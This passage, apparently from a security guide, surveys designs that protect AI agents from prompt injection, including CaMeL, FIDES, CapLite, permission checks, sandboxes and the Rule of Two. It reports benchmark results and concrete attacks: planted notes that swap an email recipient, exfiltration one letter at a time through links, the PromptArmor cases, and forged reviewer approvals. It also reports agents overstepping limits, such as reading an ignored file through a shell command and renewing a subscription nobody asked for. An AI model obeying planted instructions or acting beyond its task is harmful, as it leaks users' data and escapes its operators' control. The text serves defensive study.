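The design also has a weakness at step 4. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the reader to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The controller then carries out the planned actions with the wrong address and sends the attacker the document. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and introduced CaMeL to fix it.

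Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. A simplified program for the request about Bob might be:

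```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = read_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the policy allows an email only if the recipient may read everything in it. The user, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and the user, Bob and Dan may read the document. What happens at the last line depends on the address that the reader found:

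- Bob's address: the interpreter sends the email, because Bob may read both files.
- An attacker's address: the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.
- Carol's address: the interpreter does the same, because Carol may not read the document.

Even Bob's real address is labeled untrusted, since it came from the notes. The email still goes out because the policy checks the address against a list of permitted readers, which the attacker can't edit.

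The split can also help privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer might be able to read the notes. The company that runs the planner would then never receive them.

### How labels combine

A value gets the combined label of everything that went into it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the rule roughly as

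label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where *z* comes from *x* and *y*. The symbol ⊔, read as "join", means the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example:

| What the label records | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Secrecy | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Who may read it | User, Bob, Carol | User, Bob, Dan | User, Bob |
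| Who may have written it | User, Bob | Bob, Carol | User, Bob, Carol |

A summary of a customer's ticket stays untrusted, even if it reads like a note from the shop's own staff. Only an explicit decision, such as the user's approval, can make it trusted.

The rule is deliberately cautious. If a planner reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, because nobody can tell exactly which words influenced its output. Storing the email in a variable avoids this by keeping the email out of the planner's conversation.

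### Actions, arguments and secrets

Integrity means that outsiders can't influence what the agent does, and confidentiality means that private information doesn't reach the wrong people. Both can fail in the sequence of actions or in the arguments, which are the values given to each tool:

| | Sequence of actions | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | An outsider adds a payment | An outsider changes who receives a payment |
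| Confidentiality | The agent's choice of action reveals a secret | An email contains a secret |

Willison's original design mainly prevents an outsider from adding actions. CaMeL's policies also protect the arguments of each action, but only where someone has written a suitable rule. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. They point out that a confidentiality rule alone doesn't prevent injection, because an attacker could still make the agent send a message, although only to people who may read its contents.

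### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program first. It hides a tool's result from the planner in a variable only if reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If the planner needs the hidden result, it can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions. The planner can also request a restricted answer from the reader, such as yes or no, which the policy may treat as safe enough to act on.

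For example, a user might ask FIDES to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The reader answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An outsider can still put a false meeting on the calendar, but can't make the planner do something else.

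Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring gave FIDES three failures, which they attributed to scoring errors or actions that its policy allowed. With no attack, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks across the benchmark's four task groups, and FIDES completed 50 per cent. An ordinary agent with the same policy checks but no hidden variables completed 42 per cent, so hiding text recovered some of the performance lost to the checks.

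The result of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the team labeled the data. AgentDojo doesn't mark its data as trusted or untrusted, so the team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair test of whether FIDES enforces its labels, but it doesn't measure how often a company would label its own data wrongly.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

The newest test of CaMeL on AgentDojo is from November 2026. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it with its authors' policies on 15 open models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. They compared it with an undefended agent and with their own system, CapLite. These are the averages:

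| | Undefended | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Successful attacks, of 13,935 | 2,322 (16.7%) | 20 (0.14%) | 0 |
| Tokens per run | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15 per cent of runs ended without the model writing a working program. The figure was 68 per cent on Granite-4.2-8B but only 3.3 per cent on Gemma-4-12B. On Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 357 in 929 to none, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 81.4 to 53.6 per cent.

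Other tests give similar results. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL, using GPT-4.1 with policies switched on, completed 40.4 per cent of tasks and that 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. The choice of model can greatly affect how many tasks CaMeL completes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier figures in which it completed 1.4 per cent of travel runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3 per cent with o4-mini-high.

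Part of the drop in completed tasks comes from the policies themselves. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies on as with them off.

Costs can be much higher when an agent operates a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running FIDES on 17 such tasks cost $76.07, or about $4.47 each.

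### Newer models and teams of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with some stronger models, but they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and used no security policies, so the results concern only the sequence of actions. In their earlier example, an injection passed between three protected agents because one agent put untrusted text into its request to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and variables, which the receiving planner can use but can't read.

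The table gives the share of tasks each model completed when there was no attack:

| Model | Undefended | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

The two stronger models lost much less than the two older ones. Fable 5's figures count its refusals as failures. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1 per cent without a defence and 84.4 per cent with either version of CaMeL.

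With CaMeL on each agent, 0.5 per cent of attacks still succeeded on GPT-4.1 and 0.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these attacks passed from one agent's data into another agent's instructions. None succeeded with multi-CaMeL. No attack had succeeded on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the test measured only CaMeL's drawbacks on that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

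### Comparing the guarantees

CapLite protects tool-call arguments more strictly than CaMeL does. Its planner reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then commits to every action that will change or send something. The agent can still look things up freely. Before each committed action, code checks that the recipient, amount, account or file matches a value the user stated exactly. An outsider therefore can't add such an action or change a planned one to use a value the user didn't give.

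CapLite would need the user to confirm Bob's address before sending him the document, because the address is only in the notes. CaMeL could send the email without confirmation if its policy allowed. Nobody answered confirmation requests in the tests, so runs that needed confirmation counted as failures, but they made up only 8 to 12 per cent of all failures. A more common cause, in 43 per cent, was a plan with a missing or wrong action.

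The stricter check did help against one attack on arguments. Xu and colleagues planted a record that matched the user's description of the intended one, such as a file with the same name. The attack succeeded against CaMeL in 2 of 104 runs and against CapLite in none.

CaMeL and CapLite ran on the same models, tasks and attacks, so their scores are comparable even though their guarantees differ. Comparing either with the published FIDES results is much less informative, because FIDES ran on GPT-4o with different policies and a different version of the attack. FIDES's higher task completion rate, 50 per cent against CaMeL's 25 per cent, therefore doesn't show that it is the more useful design.

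### Harmful requests and false messages

All these designs treat the user's request as trusted. If a user asks an agent to delete a colleague's files, the planner will write a program that does so, unless the model refuses or a policy forbids it. The same applies to hostile text that a user has copied into the request. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful requests and malicious instructions in a tool's description as outside the scope of these defences. Excluding harmful requests is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the user of a shop's chatbot may be the attacker, so the shop also needs permission checks outside the models.

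As with simpler fixed plans, an attacker can still falsify the content of an allowed message. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. They say a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted. But then the agent couldn't do its task, because it couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

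Test scores may not show this problem. The goal of one attack in AgentDojo is only to get a sentence into the agent's final answer, and Xu and colleagues left its 20 cases out of their attack success rate because CapLite doesn't defend against it. In an example with Gemma-4-12B, CapLite repeated the attacker's sentence from a review, while CaMeL didn't, because its planner never read the review.

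### Incomplete policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain the policies that define which data is untrusted and which arguments matter, and that people who receive too many requests for approval may stop reading them. This worries Willison, who has trouble with such policies himself despite two decades of work on application security.

Microsoft's approach relies on two general rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision came from a trusted conversation, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that these rules cover most practical cases. If so, a company would have far fewer rules to write, but it would still have to label its data and decide which actions are consequential.

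CapLite derives its policy from the tools' names and descriptions. When Xu and colleagues compared this policy with labels from a language model, the two agreed on which of the 74 tools could change something, but on only 57 of 79 arguments. Most disagreements involved arguments such as dates, which the model labelled as needing protection. CapLite doesn't require dates to come from the user, so an outsider might be able to move a meeting to the wrong day.

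### Branches

A program can contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder". Untrusted text can't add a branch, but it can affect which one the program takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that exploit this. For example, if a plan includes entering the user's password again when a site asks for it, an attacker needs only a page that looks like such a request.

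These attacks succeeded in 90.5 per cent of 74 test cases against an ordinary agent and in 87.8 per cent against a version of CaMeL, which therefore gave almost no protection. The team's defence, COBRA, limits in advance the values and destinations that each branch may use. It reduced the attack success rate to zero and kept 97 per cent of the agent's usefulness, though the team also designed the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count such an attack as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee about actions, because the harmful branch was already in the program. That is consistent with their definition, but the attack can still send a user's password to the wrong site.

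Branches can also leak secrets, and Garby and colleagues describe a case that CaMeL's tracking misses. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the user's bank balance is below some amount. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. A later step can send an email if the variable is still "true", which reveals that the balance is high. The planner writes the program without reading the attacker's text, so an attacker could exploit this flaw only if the program already had this structure.

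They found a second leak in the loop that reruns a failed program. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. One such leak may be tolerable, but an attacker who can cause repeated runs may learn the whole secret. Learning a four-digit PIN, for example, takes at most 14 yes-or-no answers. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't rerun failed programs, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the flaw with skipped branches.

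Costa and colleagues chose not to make FIDES prevent leaks through branches. Preventing them would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret, which they consider too restrictive. Web browsers make a similar compromise.

### When the next step depends on the text

CaMeL's plan can allow for choices that are predictable in advance, but not for a to-do list whose items could be anything. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to see a tool's result before it can choose all its actions. These tasks make up 5 per cent of the office group but more than 40 per cent of the banking and Slack groups, so how much these designs limit an agent depends heavily on what people use it for.

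One of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests involved industrial equipment and no attacker. When some agents couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, they returned data for something similar. The program that requested the data sometimes continued without detecting the substitution, because the planner had written the program before the data came back.

In 2026 Microsoft published Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that lets the user resolve some of these cases. Suppose an email contains ten tasks. If the agent opened it, the user would have to approve each consequential action. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the whole email. Once endorsed, the email counts as trusted, and the agent can carry out all ten tasks without further questions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, a model since replaced, Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks and needed an average of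 19.2 human decisions across the whole set, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent and needed 36.8.

This saves effort, but the user has to spot a planted task among the genuine ones, and a user who endorses the email without reading it carefully approves the attacker's task too. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safer approval screen to future work. Their tests assume that a person would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones.

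They also argue that the usual comparisons make secure agents look worse than they are. A blocked action counts as a failure for the secure agent, while the undefended agent acts without restriction, although many real products ask for approval before consequential actions. When no human was available to approve actions, an ordinary agent with o3-mini completed 24.3 per cent of tasks, FIDES 50.1 per cent and Prudentia 59.1 per cent. The argument is a good one for companies that already require approvals, but other companies would still complete fewer tasks with a secure agent.

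### What the proofs assume

CaMeL has no proof that covers all the programs its planner might write. FIDES has a proof of a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent takes the same steps with two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, those steps have the same effect on public data. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent taking different steps, or from how long the steps take. It assumes that the labels are correct, that the data each tool reads and writes is known, and that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

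Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that untrusted text can't add actions anywhere in a multi-CaMeL team. They assume that the agents form a tree, with each one taking requests from a single parent, and that each agent keeps to its own program. They also assume that the interpreter keeps all tool data out of the instructions, but the current software may not always do this because of the flaw with skipped branches.

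Garby and colleagues prove more in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that must not affect a certain observer, that observer is as likely to see any given result in one run as in the other. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the program finishes, which may still reveal something. The theorem also covers code that a model writes during the run, and a computer has checked the proof. They also verified the interpreter that calls the model, which leaves less room for the software to differ from what they proved.

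LLMbda still lets developers relabel untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that doing so doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but the data can then influence actions that require trust. In the banking tests, an agent built in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. Two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded, which is compatible with the proof because the proof rules out only the influence that the labels and policies forbid.

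## Permissions enforced outside the models

CaMeL and similar systems track which text influenced an action. A permission check can instead decide whether the system may carry out a proposed action, such as a £35 refund on a particular order, regardless of how the model came to propose it. In Red Hat's description, the model can propose actions, but only the software around it can authorise them.

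OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, included excessive agency in its 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications. The entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, recommends that the system performing an action check permissions on every request. OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition of the list, with research drawn from thousands of real incidents.

### What the code checks

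In the refund shop, the payment code could check four things before it pays:

| Check | Where the facts come from | A request the code would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| User | The customer's login | A refund on somebody else's order |
| Task | The open ticket's order number | A refund on an order the ticket doesn't concern |
| Resource | The payment record | A refund to a card that didn't pay for the order |
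| Limit | The price paid and the shop's caps | £500 for a £35 kettle |

None of these facts comes from a model. If the decider adds that a manager has approved an exception, the claim has no effect because the payment code has no field for it.

Checking whether an action fits the agent's assigned task is probably the easiest check to leave out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew the company's document-signing subscription, which is about to lapse, so that it can keep working. A check on vendor and amount might let the payment through, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract, so a check on the task would send the payment to a person. The task check requires someone to write down what each task permits, which is easy for refunds but much harder for an assistant that takes any request.

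The code also has to check permissions at the moment of each action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imaginary support agent much like the shop's. Its software decides permissions once, at start-up, and reuses that decision. An attacker who later compromises a scheduling component can use the old decision to reach customers' accounts, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend deciding permissions again for each request.

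OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is an attempt to make such checks portable. It defines points in an agent platform where other software can enforce written policies as the agent runs. A company would still have to write the policies and make sure that no tool could bypass those points.

### Narrow permissions that expire

A permission check can have a bug or a missing rule, so each component should also have only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. In one violation OWASP describes, a tool that only needs to read a database connects through an account that can also change and delete records. In another, a tool meant to open one user's documents connects through an account that can open everyone's. ServiceNow's agents had a similar problem when they handled a stranger's ticket with an administrator's permissions.

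Access should also end when the job does. OpenAI describes a way to arrange this:

1. A user's request creates a task token, which records who asked, which running agent will do the work and what the task permits.
2. When the agent needs a resource, a trusted service exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that covers only that resource and action.
3. Software outside the model's context uses the credential, so the model has no secret to reveal.
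4. The credential expires at the end of the task.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, which would have helped with the publishing token that Cline failed to revoke. An injection can still misuse a credential during the task, for example to issue a refund, which takes only seconds.

Withdrawing access in an emergency can also be harder than it looks. After a company stops an agent, another service can still use a token it already holds, and work already under way can continue even after the token is cancelled. OpenAI therefore advises companies to prepare for both.

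### Separate identities for reading and acting

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the shop, the model that reads tickets could run under an account that can only open one ticket and record one category. The payment code would use another account, which can issue refunds but can't open tickets. An attacker who completely controlled the reading model still couldn't use that model's account to make a payment.

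Separate identities also make the logs more useful. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a procurement agent has broad access to contracts, email and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

The split achieves little if the acting component carries out every instruction from the reading component. In the procurement case, other agents had come to accept the compromised agent's output without checking it. The acting component needs its own check, which can use the source labels described earlier if the system keeps them. The agencies also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

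### Sandboxes and network limits

A rule built into one of an agent's tools may not cover the others. In a November 2025 demonstration described in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open files on a project's ignore list, where developers often put files that hold passwords. The agent read one with a shell command instead. A sandbox can prevent this by leaving the file out of the agent's environment. If an agent must have credentials, Willison suggests credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

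Network limits control where an agent can send data, often through a list of permitted addresses. That list can contain mistakes. Antigravity's default list included a site that lets anyone set up a page and record whatever arrives there, and PromptArmor used it to get data out.

Limiting an agent to a short list of reputable sites may not prevent data theft. In January 2026, PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, which by default could reach only a few sites, including Anthropic's own service for programmers. Planted instructions gave the agent the attacker's key to that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the rule would have had to restrict which account the agent could use as well as which sites it could reach.

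A third attack leaked data one letter at a time. Claude's web-fetching tool could not open an address that the model had made up, which should have stopped it from putting private data in one. But it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out the user's name to log in. With 26 links on a page, each click can carry about 4.7 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 26). Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

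In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a stricter limit called Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison thinks well of it because it applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model to judge each request. Planted text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong, and users lose some functions. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode only for people at higher risk.

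### A compromised reviewer

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether a permission check still works after an attacker has taken over the agent that approves actions. Their pipeline had four components:

- The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, runs the other three in a fixed order.
- The Researcher, a model, retrieves information for the task.
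- The Validator, also a model, approves or refuses the proposed action.
- The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

Both models were a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model. The team ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds each, so each test condition had 108 safe trials and 72 unsafe ones.

They used two main measures:

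unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks carried out / all unsafe tasks

judgment bypass rate = attacked unsafe tasks that got past the Validator's review / all attacked unsafe tasks

The unsafe action rate measures harm, while the judgment bypass rate measures how often the attack defeated the reviewer. The two rates are the same only if there are no other checks between the reviewer's decision and the action.

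In the memory attack, a forged approval replaced the Validator's decision. In the document attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that the task already had approval. With authorization enabled, the Executor acted only if the approval carried a valid signed token and a separate policy permitted the action.

| Attack | Authorization | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
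|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

In the memory attack, authorization stopped every unsafe action even though the Validator remained compromised. The bypass rate was 100 per cent because the team had replaced the Validator with code that always forged an approval, so the rate doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool a real model. The three seeds also add little, since no model was making the decision.

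Authorization made no difference to unsafe tasks under the document attack, because the Validator refused all of them without it. The false approval was so blatant that the Validator also blocked about half of the safe tasks. Authorization can't explain the fall in that share from 59.3 to 49.1 per cent, because it can only refuse actions that the Validator has approved. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two figures overlap, so the difference may well be chance.

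### What a signature shows

The tokens used HMAC, which combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the same key can repeat the calculation to confirm that the message has not changed. Each token covered one task and its permitted resources, and worked only once.

Safin and colleagues then ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter. They repeated the memory attack with one seed and an attacker who held the signing key:

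| Checks in use | Unsafe action rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The attacker could sign any forged approval, so the token check accepted them all. The policy check rejected them because it compared the action with what the rules allowed, regardless of the signature. A signature shows that someone with the key approved an action, but not that the action is permitted. For example, a £500 refund for a £35 kettle is still wrong even with a genuine signature from the shop's decider.

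Signed tokens should still stop an attacker without the key from inventing an approval, moving one to another task or using it twice, though the team did not test this. With HMAC, the Executor needs the secret key to check a token, so it could also create one. A public-key signature would let the Executor check tokens without being able to sign them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both signed commands and a policy decision for each request, and the ablation is a good reason not to rely on signatures alone.

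The policy's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because in the main tests the policy used the same labels that the team used to grade the results, so it could hardly be wrong about which tasks were unsafe. The team repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same people wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A company writing rules for work it can't fully predict would probably leave gaps. The list also covered only actions and resources, so it could not have caught a permitted action taken for the wrong customer.

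### Reducing wrongful refusals

A safe agent is of little use if it refuses half its legitimate work. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model, between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer removed claims that someone had already approved the task and kept the other details. In the document attack, wrongful blocking fell from 49.1 to 7.4 per cent.

The Observer could not approve or block an action, and the team did not treat it as a security control. It removed the false claim in 97.2 per cent of attacked trials, but every attack made the claim openly, and subtler wording might get through. The judgment bypass rate rose from 0 to 4.2 per cent, or 3 of the 72 unsafe trials. The team attributes this to the Validator, which stopped rejecting tasks out of general suspicion and made a few mistakes when it began to judge them individually. In this version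 of the document attack, authorization did have unsafe actions to stop, and it stopped all three.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A designer can also look for dangerous combinations of abilities before writing detailed rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and Willison considers the outgoing channel generally the easiest to remove.

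Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and covers more kinds of harm:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrusted content |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing something |
| If an agent has all three | Remove one | Remove one, or supervise the agent |

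The shop's original decider reads a summary that a customer can influence, and it can send money. It has almost no way to send private data to an outsider, so the trifecta doesn't describe its main risk. The Rule of Two does, because the payment system is sensitive and issuing a refund changes its state. The redesigned shop passes both checks because the only model that reads the ticket has no tools.

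Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or it could work in a test environment without private data. The third option is to let it read everything but send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Like the permission checks, the rule depends on people knowing their own systems, including indirect channels such as the shared cache in the Cline case. It can also miss a risk if a designer applies it to each agent separately. An agent that reads the web and an agent that sends company data may each satisfy the rule, but together they have all three properties if one can direct the other.

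The limit applies within a session, and Meta allows an agent to change its abilities partway through. For example, it could browse the web, permanently lose the ability to communicate, and then gain access to internal systems. A new session removes untrusted text only if the agent doesn't carry it over in long-term memory. Meta also warns that following the rule doesn't prevent false answers, and that a person may approve a request without reading it.

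### Asking a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool that performs the action. A tool that posts to social media would then require approval every time, whichever agent called it.

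For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This seems weaker than it sounds, because agents built on similar models can make the same mistake. For high-stakes actions, the agencies would also require a person's approval. Their overall advice is stricter, and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. In the shop, "Allow the refund tool?" would be almost useless. A better approval request would give the amount, the order, the card that will receive the money and any earlier refunds, with the customer's reason marked as the customer's own claim. Code should take these details from the shop's records and the exact action awaiting approval, because if a model wrote the request,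 an injection could make a bad refund look routine.

Frequent permission requests wear reviewers down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, perhaps because a plan gives them more to disagree with. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had avoided some requests by writing a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules effectively allowed any command.

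To test reviewers' attention more directly, Anthropic's research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful.

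Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so also requiring human approval would have reduced the misses only to 110. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is large. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A shop could keep approval requests rare by letting code handle refunds within set limits and asking staff only about larger ones. Staff are more likely to read five unusual refund requests a day than 500 routine ones.

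Some attacks would probably get past an attentive reviewer too. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks routine but installs a second package that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and a person who saw only the command might well approve it. In a sandbox with no private data or credentials, the second package would have little to steal.
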